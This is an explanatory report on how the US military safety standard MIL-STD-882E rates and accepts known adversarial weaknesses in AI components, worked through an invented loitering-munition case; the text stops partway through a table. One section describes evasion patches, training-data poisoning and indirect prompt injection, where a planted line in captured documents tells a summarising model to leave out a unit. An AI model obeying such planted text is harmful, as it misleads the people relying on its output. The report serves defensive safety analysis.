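# Accepting known adversarial weaknesses in military AI under MIL-STD-882E

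## What does MIL-STD-882E require, and what is an adversarial weakness?

MIL-STD-882E is the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, the branch of engineering that tries to prevent equipment from causing accidental harm. It gives the people who design and buy military equipment a common method for finding dangers, rating them, reducing them and getting an official to sign for whatever danger is left. The method covers both hardware and software, from first design to disposal.

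An adversarial weakness is a known way in which an opponent can make an AI component give a wrong output by altering its inputs, training data or surroundings. Testers can often find such weaknesses, but developers can seldom remove them completely. The difficulty arises when program managers know of a weakness they cannot fully fix but want to field the equipment anyway. System safety was developed to deal with unintended failures, such as a cracked seal or a valve that opens late, whereas an adversarial weakness causes harm when someone deliberately exploits it.

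### The eight steps

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) binds a contractor when a contract cites it. If the contract cites the standard but none of its optional tasks, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory. The standard defines a mishap as an event or series of events that unintentionally causes death, injury, occupational illness, loss of property or environmental damage. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap.

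The general requirements set out a process of eight steps:

1. The program manager, who is the government official in charge of the acquisition, and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards. They also set up a hazard tracking system, a log that holds each hazard with its risk assessments, mitigations, test results and acceptances.
2. They identify hazards by analysing the hardware, the software, the interfaces (including those with people), the intended use and the operating environment. Mishap records and experience with similar systems feed into this.
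3. They rate each hazard for severity and probability.
4. They list possible mitigations in a fixed order of preference. Best is a design that removes the hazard altogether. After that come design changes that reduce the risk, engineered features that interrupt the accident, warning devices and, last of all, signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For hazards in the two worst severity categories, a program should avoid relying on that last group alone.
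5. They choose among the mitigations, weighing cost, feasibility and effectiveness, and put them in place.
6. They check by analysis, test, demonstration or inspection that the mitigations exist and work.
7. Before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard, an official accepts the risk. Separate acquisition instructions name that official. If the risk is Serious or High, the user representative, a command or agency that speaks for the system's users, must formally concur first.
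8. After fielding, the program office keeps the log current. If a new hazard turns up, or a known one proves riskier than the program had thought, the risk goes back for a fresh acceptance.

This sequence allows a program to field equipment with an unrepaired hazard. The goal is to eliminate the hazard "if possible", and otherwise to reduce the risk to the lowest acceptable level that cost, schedule and performance allow. The right official must accept the risk before the program exposes people to a known hazard.

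### Severity, probability and the matrix

Step 3 rests on three tables. The first sorts the possible outcome into four severity categories.

| Severity category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10M or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put three or more people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1M to under $10M |
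| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness that costs one or more work days | Moderate and reversible | $100K to under $1M |
| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness that costs no work day | Minimal | Under $100K |

Meeting the threshold in any one column is enough to place a hazard in a severity category. The loss of a $10M aircraft with nobody near it therefore falls in the same category as a death, and the scale has no higher category for ten deaths than for one.

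The second table gives the probability level, with one description for a single item over its life and another for the whole fleet or inventory.

| Probability level | Single item | Fleet or inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | Likely to happen often | Happens continuously |
| Probable (B) | Will happen several times | Will happen frequently |
| Occasional (C) | Likely to happen at some time | Will happen several times |
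| Remote (D) | Unlikely but possible | Unlikely, but one can reasonably expect it |
| Improbable (E) | So unlikely that one may assume it will not happen | Unlikely but possible |
| Eliminated (F) | Cannot happen | Cannot happen |

Under the standard, numbers are generally preferable to these phrases when representative data on frequency exist. Programs use the phrases when such data don't exist. The standard describes Improbable as less than one in a million. Level F is for hazards that are no longer present, and doctrine, training, warnings or protective equipment cannot reduce a hazard to that level. This rule matters for adversarial weaknesses because a program that cannot fix the AI component will often turn to operator training.

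The third table combines the other two into a risk level.

| Severity | A (Frequent) | B (Probable) | C (Occasional) | D (Remote) | E (Improbable) | F (Eliminated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Catastrophic) | High | High | High | Serious | Medium | Eliminated |
| 2 (Critical) | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| 3 (Marginal) | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
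| 4 (Negligible) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Eliminated |

Engineers write each rating as a number for severity and a letter for likelihood. In 1D, the 1 means Catastrophic, so the mishap could, for example, kill someone. The D means Remote, so the mishap is unlikely but possible in the life of an item. A 1D risk is Serious, while the more likely 1C is High and the less likely 1E is Medium. The Catastrophic row has no Low rating, so a hazard that could kill someone stays at Medium or above until the program eliminates it. Lowering a rating from 1D to 1E also removes the need for the user representative's concurrence, which is required for Serious risks but not Medium ones.

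MIL-STD-882E has additional tables for software, on the grounds that, unlike with hardware, nobody can estimate a software function's probability of failure from past records.

A military department may also approve its own version of the definitions or the matrix, so risk labels can vary between organizations, and the code 1D is more consistent than the word "Serious". An Air Force supplement for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, classes a risk that is Serious under MIL-STD-882E as Medium in the centre's own matrix, and a group or division commander or director can then approve it.

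### Initial, target and event risk

A hazard's risk rating can change over time. The 2012 edition defines three kinds of risk. Initial risk is the first assessment, which stays fixed as a baseline. Target risk is the level the program manager plans to reach through mitigation. Event risk is the risk of a particular hardware and software configuration during a particular event, such as a test, a demonstration or fielding. One system may need several event-risk assessments and acceptances.

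"Residual risk" was deliberately left off the list. The previous edition, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), used "residual mishap risk" for the risk that remained once a program had carried out or exhausted its mitigations. Rodriguez (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference briefing on the new definitions, gave two reasons for dropping the term. In March 2007 the department had begun to require risk acceptance before any exposure to a known hazard, whereas the old concept called for acceptance at a single point. The old term had also encouraged programs to "close" hazards and stop looking for ways to reduce the risk further.

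People still say "residual risk" because it is convenient. Below, it means the risk that remains after the chosen mitigations are in place. The closest term in the 2012 edition is the event risk of the configuration a program is about to field.

### Which edition is in force

The current edition is the 2012 text as amended by Change 1 of 27 September 2023. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists the amendments as new wording on civilian harm, a broader reference to the acquisition instructions, more binding contractual language in one paragraph, and minor editorial fixes. None of these changes alters the severity, probability or risk tables.

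None of them concerns AI either. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023), a talk that gave the speaker's own views, pointed out that MIL-STD-882E contains no guidance on AI or machine learning. The headquarters of Air Force Materiel Command had already drafted a revision F in January 2021, with a cover letter that called the existing guidance on these subjects "woefully lacking." According to the letter, software hazard analysis had for years assumed deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. The draft brought machine learning into the software safety process, but its criticality matrix for AI was unfinished.

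In February 2021 the department then decided to set up a joint working group, which could recommend revising the standard, cancelling it or adopting one from outside government. According to Hales, the group identified 31 outside candidates and judged only one worth a full evaluation, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. The group rejected it in December 2022. One fault it found was that the SAE standard did not require approval before exposing people to a hazard, which suggests that the department considers the signature in step 7 very important.

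DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that the working group's technical members had counted 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. Their slides do not list the gaps, so they do not show how many concern AI. Revision F would follow only if the working group recommended it and the Defense Standardization Council approved it, and a revision G might come later.

There is no public sign that revision F has appeared. In September 2025, a Department of Defense web page still described the group's task as updating MIL-STD-882E. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), an entry in a commercial catalogue of engineering standards, listed Change 1 as "active, Most Current" in June 2026. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026), an August paper on how defence programs conceive of risk, cites the 2023 edition. A program that fields an AI component today therefore uses tables from 2012.

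### Kinds of adversarial weakness

The standard reference on such attacks is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. It classifies the attacks and the defences against them. Three of its classes matter most for safety.

An opponent can leave the AI component alone and alter its inputs by changing what its sensors pick up. This is called evasion. NIST has illustrated it with stray road markings that mislead a driverless car and could send it into oncoming traffic. An image classifier uses millions of numerical settings, acquired in training, to turn pixels into a score for each label, and it reports the label with the highest score. Evasion works because some patterns raise a label's score without looking like anything to a human. An opponent can search for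 such a pattern on a similar model of its own and then print it.

In data poisoning, an attacker acts earlier, adding doctored examples to the training data. These might be pictures of armoured vehicles with a small painted mark, labelled "civilian truck". The model learns to treat the mark as a sign of a truck. It may then pass every acceptance test, because the test pictures do not contain the mark.

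Planted instructions affect language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. An opponent who expects a model to summarise captured documents could add a line to one of them saying to leave a certain unit out of the summary, and the model may follow the instruction. This is usually called prompt injection. It is indirect when the instruction is in material the model processes, as here, rather than from the person using the model.

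Safety engineers have started to include such attacks among causal factors, the mechanisms that trigger a hazard. Green reproduced a catalogue of these factors for AI systems. It lists corrupted training data among the factors that arise before deployment, and adversarial attacks, including deception and the insertion of false data, among those that arise after it.

### Why a repair usually leaves something behind

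Programmers can often fix an ordinary software fault by correcting the faulty lines of code. A trained model's behaviour is spread across all its parameters, so developers have no faulty lines to correct and must use indirect remedies, most commonly retraining and filtering.

Developers retrain a classifier against a deceptive pattern by adding correctly labeled pictures of the pattern to the training data. This tends to help against that pattern and similar ones. But there are far too many possible patterns to cover, and an opponent can search for new ones that fool the retrained model. Heavy training of this kind can also make the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures, which is a separate safety problem for a weapon.

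A filter screens inputs before they reach the model and rejects suspicious ones, but it makes mistakes. Making it stricter blocks more attacks but also rejects more genuine images. An opponent who knows about the filter can look for a pattern that fools both the filter and the model. Poisoned data require a different kind of screening, because someone has to find a few doctored examples among perhaps millions. Planted instructions are a more fundamental problem, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is processing as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell them apart.

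Published assessments support this view. When NIST announced an earlier edition of its taxonomy, it told developers that there was "no foolproof defense". The 2025 edition pairs each class of attack with mitigations and their limits, according to the OECD's catalogue of AI policies. NIST introduces it by saying that AI technologies "remain vulnerable to attacks" despite their progress. These judgements about the field as a whole make it reasonable to expect that some weakness will survive repair, but its size in any one classifier has to be measured by testing that classifier.

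### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A program is preparing to field a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area, finds a target and destroys itself by diving into it. An image classifier picks out vehicles on the ground and labels them. A human operator watches and can abort the attack.

During testing, the program learns that a patterned panel placed beside a vehicle makes the classifier report a hostile launcher. The panel works in 40% of passes. In 25% of those, the operator fails to abort. Multiplying the two gives

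0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10,

so one pass in ten over a vehicle with a panel beside it ends in an attack on something that is not a launcher.

The program cannot fully repair the fault. If it entered the panel in its hazard log and followed the order of preference in step 4, it would first look for a design without the weakness and find none that still does the job. It would then consider retraining the classifier, which counts as a design change, followed by a filter on the camera image (an engineered feature), an on-screen alert (a warning device), and finally training operators to recognize the panel. Each might lower the 40% or the 25%, but none would justify level F, because the classifier could still mistake a vehicle for a launcher.

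The 10% also applies only once a panel is in place. The tests didn't measure how often an enemy would put one there, so the figure is not yet a probability in the standard's sense.

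## Does harm caused by an enemy count as a mishap?

The munition's program can enter the panel in its hazard log only if the panel exposes a hazard as the standard defines one, which is uncertain. The standard says a mishap involves "unintentional" harm and a hazard is a condition that could lead to an "unplanned" event, but it does not specify whose intentions and plans count. If an enemy props a panel beside a civilian truck and the munition destroys the truck, the enemy planned the event and wanted the harm, but the operator and the designers did neither.

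Under the exclusion reading, anyone's intention counts, including the enemy's, so the strike is an act of war and falls outside system safety. Under the inclusion reading, only the intentions of the people who build and use the system count, so the destroyed truck is a mishap.

### The case for exclusion

The foreword to MIL-STD-882E commits the Department of Defense to protecting personnel from "accidental" death and property from accidental destruction. Few people would call an enemy attack accidental. The definition of a mishap expressly includes planned events only when they damage the environment, which suggests that the drafters meant to leave out other planned harm.

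The military's rules for counting mishaps after they happen also largely exclude harm caused by an enemy. They are set out in the Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), an instruction (DoDI 6055.07) that MIL-STD-882E lists among its applicable documents. Officials first decide whether a mishap occurred and then check it against 21 exemptions. One exemption covers damage or injury "by direct action of an enemy", including harm during manoeuvres in response to hostile fire. Another covers sabotage, terrorism, riots and criminal acts. If an exemption applies, the procedure stops, apart from some record-keeping on injuries to the department's own personnel. A reporting matrix from the Department of the Navy (2018) similarly covers events in a combat zone that do not result from direct enemy action. The mishap records that programs consult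 when looking for hazards therefore largely omit harm caused by an enemy.

Security also has its own process, in which an authorizing official accepts the cybersecurity risk. MIL-STD-882E states that it is not intended to make safety staff responsible for managing hazards in other disciplines. If safety engineers also handled attacks, two officials might judge the same weakness by different criteria.

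There is also a common-sense argument against treating every vulnerability to an enemy as a safety hazard. An enemy missile can go through the thin door of a supply truck and kill the driver. The door is a condition of the truck, and the truck's designers did not intend the death, but it would be odd to log the door as a hazard. If every such vulnerability were logged, the hazard log of any combat vehicle would become a study of how well it survives battle.

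### The case for inclusion

The classifier's tendency to mistake a certain pattern for a launcher is a condition of the system that exists before an enemy is involved. The enemy supplies a causal factor, and the standard's definition of that term is not limited to non-hostile mechanisms. Green's catalogue already includes adversarial attacks. The standard also defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage, without mentioning intent. Programs must also consider effects on the public, and the operating environment they analyse for a weapon normally contains an enemy.

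Suppose a farmer's striped tarpaulin happens to resemble the panel, and the munition attacks the farmer's truck. This is an accident under any reading of the standard, so the program would have to log the misidentification. The flaw in the classifier and the harm are the same as before. Excluding harm caused by an enemy would therefore leave the hazard in the log, but its probability estimate would cover only accidental resemblances and ignore the chance that someone would make the pattern on purpose.

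The reporting instruction also supports exclusion less than it first seems to. Officials ask whether the outcome was intended before they reach the exemptions, and if it was, there was no mishap. The exemptions include sabotage, murder and enemy attacks, which someone always intends. If anyone's intention were enough, the question about intent would already exclude these events, and there would be no need to exempt them. The list makes more sense if "intended" means intended by the department's own side. This isn't conclusive, because drafters sometimes add exemptions out of caution, and the instruction's definitions apply only to the instruction. Still, the U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 3750.6R CH-4* (2009), on aviation safety, included a form called the "Direct Enemy Action Mishap Report", so the Navy has at least used "mishap" for harm that an enemy caused.

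The exemption for enemy action does not extend to suspected friendly fire. The Department of Defense defines friendly fire as forces mistakenly or accidentally harming their own side while firing at an enemy or at "what is thought to be a hostile force". The instruction requires notification within 48 hours and both a legal and a safety investigation. If a panel led the munition to strike an American truck, the incident would closely fit this definition, even though an enemy had deliberately caused the mistake.

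This suggests an answer to the objection about the truck door. The enemy's own weapon does the harm when a missile goes through the door, but when the panel works, the enemy only misleads the American munition that does the harm. A program could log the harm its own system might do to the wrong target and leave the rest to the engineers who study survival in combat. Some cases would remain awkward, such as poisoned training data, which could count as sabotage. The sabotage exemption, unlike the one for enemy action, makes no exception for friendly fire.

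### What the autonomous weapons directive counts as a failure

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the Department of Defense's policy on weapons that select or engage targets with some degree of automation. It covers the hypothetical munition because the classifier picks the target and the operator can only stop the attack.

The directive defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, or an inability to perform as intended or designed. The possible causes it lists include human error, malfunctions and coding errors, but also enemy cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys and "other enemy countermeasures or actions". Spoofing means feeding a sensor false signals, and a decoy is an object that passes for a target. The panel resembles both, so the munition's mistake is a failure under the directive even if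 an enemy caused it.

The directive aims to minimize failures that could lead to an unintended engagement, which it defines as force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets". Under this definition, an engagement can be unintended even if the enemy meant to cause it.

The connection to MIL-STD-882E is less clear. One paragraph requires system safety, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity suited to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by unauthorized parties. It cites both MIL-STD-882E and the department's cybersecurity instruction without assigning either to a particular task, so the safety standard could be read as covering interference. A later paragraph, on the duties of the military departments, assigns software system safety to MIL-STD-882E and cybersecurity to the cybersecurity instruction. The duty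 to make AI resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing" appears in a third paragraph, which does not cite the safety standard.

So the directive supports inclusion without requiring it. Its definitions apply only within the directive, so its definition of "failure" does not change the standard's definition of "mishap". But it would be odd for a program bound by both documents to report the panel as a cause of failure under the directive and leave it out of the hazard log under the standard. The directive also does not cover unarmed systems. If the same classifier flew on an unarmed surveillance drone and passed its labels to a commander, the argument for inclusion would have to rest on the safety standard's wording alone.

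This wording may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* discussed it. The deadline was 3 September, but no new text appears to be public, so the 2023 definition of failure is the latest available.

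According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, the memorandum requires agencies to use contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they rely on. This requirement fits intrusion better than deception, because a panel that deceives the system leaves its software unchanged.

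### What Change 1 added on civilian harm

The 2023 amendment to MIL-STD-882E gives some further support for counting harm caused by an enemy as a mishap when the victims are civilians. According to Hales, the amendment made three additions on civilian harm. The foreword now commits the department to "mitigating risk of civilian harm", and the word "accidental" does not qualify this phrase, although it qualifies the neighbouring ones. A new definition covers deaths and injuries of civilians, and damage to civilian objects, that result from military operations during hostilities. The amendment also adds requirements on civilian harm to the examples of requirements that a program must identify and write into its specifications.

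The new definition doesn't depend on intent and assumes that fighting is under way, so it is hard to argue that the amended standard covers only peacetime accidents. But the amendments Hales lists don't change the definitions of hazard and mishap, and the process still depends on those two terms. A program could comply by listing a civilian-harm requirement in its specification without ever rating the panel as a hazard.

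The amendment came out of the department's 2022 action plan on civilian harm. One item directed officials to include features such as a way to abort after launch, a way to make the weapon safe and an adjustable explosive yield in safety reviews of future weapons. The operator's abort control on the loitering munition is one such feature. A separate objective, on reducing target misidentification, is closer to what the panel does, but the change to MIL-STD-882E did not come from that objective.

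It is unclear whether the plan still stands in 2026. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 and included new material on civilian harm, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Joint Staff spokesperson called the greater focus on civilian harm a key update. The revision is evidence that civilian harm remains part of official doctrine, but not that the 2022 plan survives, because targeting doctrine governs how forces choose targets, while the plan also dealt with how engineers design weapons. The wording in MIL-STD-882E does not depend on the plan and will stay until the department amends the standard again.

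### An argument from car safety

The most direct argument for inclusion comes from outside the US government. Niklas Braun and three colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig, who bring ideas from automated driving to defence, make it in *Managing Inherent Risk*. They read "mishap" in MIL-STD-882E and its British counterpart as harm that the designers and operators did not intend, which includes harm caused by an enemy.

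Braun and his colleagues separate the cause of a risk from its context. When a carmaker puts an automated car on the road, the car causes new risks, and traffic is the context, which the carmaker has to take as given. In a cyber-attack, the attacker is the cause and the car is part of the context, but people still expect the carmaker to protect the car, because its design affects how much harm an attack can do. They conclude that safety engineering must account for malicious action, both physical and digital.

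They then divide the risks of a defence system into three categories, using a missile battery that protects a city as their example:

- **Unintended harm by the system.** Debris from an interception falls on a house, or a missile launches without a command. Collateral damage belongs here, and engineers should reduce it as they would in a civilian product.
- **Intended harm by the system.** The missile destroys the attacking aircraft. Reducing this harm would defeat the purpose of the battery, so military decisions and the law of armed conflict govern it.
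- **Harm by the external threat.** The aircraft gets through and bombs the city. The battery exists to reduce this risk, and the reduction has to justify the unintended harm that the battery may cause.

The paper excludes cyber threats from the external-threat category because they are not the kind of threat the battery is there to counter. It does not assign them to another category, but its earlier conclusion means that engineers still have to deal with them.

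The paper does not discuss deceptive patterns, but its categories suggest where the panel belongs. The munition is meant to destroy launchers, not panels, so the reasoning behind the cyber exception would also keep the panel out of the external-threat category. An American weapon hitting something its operator did not mean to hit looks like unintended harm by the system, and the friendly-fire rule suggests the same conclusion. However, this is a workshop paper that proposes a framework and invites experts to respond. It has no official standing, and a contractor could not cite it to settle what a contract requires.

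### Both readings applied to the munition

The result depends partly on what the munition hits.

| What the munition hits because of a panel | Exclusion reading | Inclusion reading | Reporting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American truck | Enemy action, not a mishap | Mishap | Friendly fire, with a safety and a legal investigation |
| A civilian truck | Enemy action, not a mishap | Mishap | Fits the definition of a mishap unless officials treat it as direct enemy action |
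| An enemy's empty truck, left as bait | Enemy action, not a mishap | Arguably not a mishap, since the main cost is a wasted munition | Probably none |

The inclusion reading fits the first two rows better. Under it, a strike on an American truck that would be treated as friendly fire afterward also counts as a possible mishap beforehand. It also treats the panel and the farmer's tarpaulin alike. But the department does not appear to have published a ruling on the question, and a program manager could cite the standard's text to defend the exclusion reading.

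Exclusion would do less damage if the security process reliably covered what the safety process left out. It might cover poisoned training data, because an attacker has to tamper with something the program owns. The panel is a harder case because an attacker can put it up without a password or touching a computer. A cybersecurity team could reasonably consider it a matter for weapons engineers, while the safety engineers could just as reasonably consider it enemy action.

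If both declined, Directive 3000.09 would still require realistic testing against adaptive adversaries, and the 40% and 25% figures would remain in a test report. But MIL-STD-882E would not require anyone to rate the risk or work through the mitigations in order of preference. No official would have to formally accept the risk of this particular weakness before troops used the munition, although some autonomous weapons go through a senior review. The users' representative would also have no chance to object.

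The gap could continue after the munition is fielded. For the two most serious classes of system-related mishap, the reporting instruction requires the program office to analyse the hazards that contributed and recommend changes to the equipment. If officials classed a strike on a civilian truck as direct enemy action, that requirement would not apply, and the program could keep fielding the munition without reconsidering the panel.

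## How would severity and software control be rated?

If the munition's program follows the inclusion reading, it enters the panel in its hazard log and must rate that hazard. MIL-STD-882E calls for two ratings when software is involved. The first combines severity with probability, as for any hazard. The second combines severity with how much control the software has over dangerous hardware, and it determines how much analysis and testing the program must do.

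### From a wrong label to a death

A wrong label leads to a death only if the operator also fails to abort and the explosion reaches someone, such as the driver of the mislabelled truck.

A hazard is Catastrophic if it "could result in" death, so one possible death is enough. A program can't lower the severity category by showing that most trucks in the area are empty, because the chance that someone is inside is part of the probability rating. Programs must also consider effects on the public, so a civilian driver's death counts as much as an American soldier's. The munition's warhead is meant to destroy a vehicle, so it could clearly kill anyone inside.

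One hazard can lead to several mishaps, and the program rates each of them. It could rate the loss of an empty $200,000 truck as Marginal, with a higher probability than the death of a driver, but it would still have to include an entry for the death.

The repairs the program considered for the panel would change how often the munition hits the wrong vehicle, but not how much harm a wrong hit causes. A smaller warhead might lower the severity, but one too weak to kill a driver would be of little use against a launcher. The severity therefore stays at 1, and whether the risk is High, Serious or Medium depends only on the probability level.

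Change 1 broadened the standard's idea of civilian harm but left the severity scale unchanged. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, a Department of Defense briefing (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), lists displacement, lost livelihoods and loss of access to essential goods among the effects of such harm. The severity table has no column for these effects, so if the munition destroyed an unoccupied truck carrying a town's only water pump, the program would rate the loss by its cost, unless it could show that people might die for lack of water.

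### When the classifier misses a real threat

An opponent may want the opposite error. Patterned netting over a real launcher could make the classifier report a truck. The munition would then fly on, and the launcher could later fire on a base and kill soldiers.

This path also ends in a death, but the enemy's rocket causes it. The standard defines a safety-critical function as one whose failure "will directly result" in a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. A missed launcher leads to a death only if it then fires, its rocket hits someone and no other weapon stops it first. The program could reasonably treat the miss as a failed mission and leave it out of the hazard log.

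The severity table covers death and injury, environmental damage and monetary loss. Mission failure is not a criterion and is instead a matter for performance testing. If the munition cost less than $100,000 and crashed harmlessly at the end of its flight, the loss would be rated Negligible, however badly the commander needed the launcher destroyed.

The case is different for a protective system. Suppose the same classifier helped guard a base by identifying incoming drones. A missed drone would hit the people the system was there to defend, with little else to stop it. The standard defines safety-critical items to include those that mitigate a Catastrophic hazard as well as those that contribute to one. A program would have good grounds for rating this failure Catastrophic, although Braun and his colleagues would probably still classify the deaths as harm caused by the external threat.

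### Why software gets a second rating

Section 4.4 of the standard says that an assessment of software "cannot rely solely on the risk severity and probability", because most software is specific to one application and has no useful record of past failures. The Department of Defense therefore requires programs to consider how much control the software has.

The section applies to a trained classifier even though the text dates from 2012. The standard defines software as computer instructions and data that enable a computer to perform computational or control functions, and a classifier's parameters are such data.

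Its reasoning applies less well to the munition, because testers did measure how often the panel fools the classifier. The number they lack concerns the enemy rather than the software.

Programs first assign each software function to one of five software control categories.

| Software control category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Autonomous (1) | Controls potentially dangerous hardware, with no possibility of planned detection and intervention to prevent a mishap |
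| Semi-autonomous (2) | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately |
| Redundant fault tolerant (3) | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions. In both cases, redundant and independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition |
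| Influential (4) | Supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap |
| No safety impact (5) | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety-significant information |

The criticality matrix then combines the category with severity to give the software criticality index.

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
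|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The matrix resembles the risk matrix, but its index determines how much effort the program must put into examining the software, not the level of risk. The index doesn't account for likelihood. An index of 1 requires more examination but doesn't mean the design is unacceptable. The required work is known as level-of-rigor tasks.

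| Software criticality index | Required tasks | Risk recorded if tasks are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, plus in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
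| 5 | None | Not a safety matter |

Under the last column, if the tasks at index 1 are "unspecified or incomplete", the program records the software's contribution to risk as High. The program manager must then decide in writing whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment for acceptance of a High risk.

### The munition in these tables

On an ordinary flight, the classifier controls where the munition goes, but the operator has a working link and enough time to abort, which suggests software control category 2. If the link drops before the dive, nobody can intervene and the category is 1. Programs must assess hazards across all the system's modes, so this one must also account for flights on which the link drops. The choice of category doesn't affect the software criticality index, because both give an index of 1 when severity is Catastrophic.

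To reach index 2, the program would have to redesign the munition so that an operator must approve every attack, and add redundant, independent safeguards. In return, it would avoid only the code analysis. That would matter little for a classifier, because the code that runs a neural network is mostly routine arithmetic, and reviewers could find every line correct while the panel still worked. Testing is the task most likely to expose the weakness, and the standard requires it at every index except 5.

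An unarmed surveillance drone is harder to rate. If the same classifier only passes labels to a commander, category 3 fits better than category 4, provided the redundant safeguards that category 3 describes exist. If they don't, a cautious program would choose category 2, which again gives index 1. Category 4 is for "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for Marginal and Negligible harm, and a label that could send a missile at the wrong truck is safety-critical by the same definitions. The standard isn't consistent here, though, since its matrix has a cell for Catastrophic severity in category 4, which gives index 3.

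### Is the operator an independent safeguard?

Category 2 assumes "independent safety mechanisms", but the standard doesn't define "independent". In engineering, the word usually means that whatever defeats one safeguard does not also defeat the other. An operator who studies the camera image can meet this test, because the pattern that fools the classifier looks like a painted panel to a person. But if the operator sees only a few blurred pixels in a box marked "launcher", they have little evidence besides the classifier's own answer, so the panel may fool both the classifier and the operator.

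In the munition's tests, operators stopped three out of four of the mistaken attacks, so they were evidently not just following the label. The tests don't show why they let the rest through. They may have reacted too late or trusted the label over a poor image. The program could find out by repeating the passes with the label hidden and asking operators what they see. If they recognized the truck much more often without the label, the label would be causing some of the failures.

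The 10% figure holds either way. It is based on the operators' failure rate in passes where the classifier had already made a mistake, so it includes any influence the label had on them. The estimate would be wrong if the program instead used an abort rate from exercises in which the label was usually right or the errors were obvious.

Engineers who work on AI safety for the Navy recognize the problem. Green lists operators who "overly trust" an AI system, and operators who ignore it, among the system's possible failures. *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022), a conference paper on the documents contractors should deliver, recommends interdependency analysis. For each function, this method identifies what the human and the machine can observe about each other, what they can predict and what they can direct. Applied to the munition, it would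 show whether the operator has any evidence that did not come through the classifier.

If the operator doesn't count as independent, the classifier moves to category 1 and the index remains 1. The program can therefore complete the matrix without deciding whether the operator counts as independent, but it will have to decide when it gives the weakness a risk level.

### When the tasks are finished and the weakness remains

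If the program carries out every index 1 task and testing turns up the panel, the automatic High rating no longer applies, because that rating was for missing work. The findings go into the hazard log and then through the ordinary risk process. But the mandatory sections don't specify a risk level for a software defect that a program has found and can't repair. They refer to Appendix B, which is guidance only, for an example of how to assign one.

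So a program that skips the tasks automatically gets a High rating. If it completes them and finds the panel, it has to argue for a rating, which may still be High but leaves more room for judgement.

A program could also run all the tests suggested in Appendix B, report the tasks complete and never learn about the panel. The standard requires "in-depth safety-specific testing" but leaves the choice of tests to the program. Appendix B's suggestions include failure modes and effects testing and out-of-bounds testing, but not tests in which someone tries to deceive the software. Out-of-bounds testing feeds software values outside its permitted range, and it would miss the panel because every pixel in a photograph of the panel is within range. A sceptical reviewer could point out that, under Appendix B, insufficient evidence should itself count as risk. A contractor could reply that the appendix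 isn't binding.

Table B-I in the appendix gives example criteria for rating software defects. For Catastrophic and Critical mishaps, the rating depends mostly on how many barriers remain after the defect occurs. A barrier can be a human action or an interlock, which is a device that blocks a dangerous action unless some condition is met.

| Risk level | What stands between the defect and a Catastrophic or Critical mishap |
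|---|---|
| High | Nothing: the defect can lead directly to the mishap, or no independent interlock remains |
| Serious | One independent interlock or human action |
| Medium | Two independent interlocks or human actions |
| Low | Three independent interlocks or human actions |

If the link works and the operator judges the image for themselves, one human action remains and the defect is Serious. Without the link, no interlock or human action remains and the defect is High. If the operator relies on the label, the rating is unclear because the wording, "one independent functioning interlock or human action", is ambiguous. If "independent" describes only the interlock, any operator counts and the defect is Serious. If it also describes the human action, this operator doesn't count and the defect is High. The stricter reading fits the table's purpose better, since a check that fails whenever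 the classifier fails adds no protection.

| Situation | Software control category | Software criticality index | Level under Table B-I |
|---|---|---|---|
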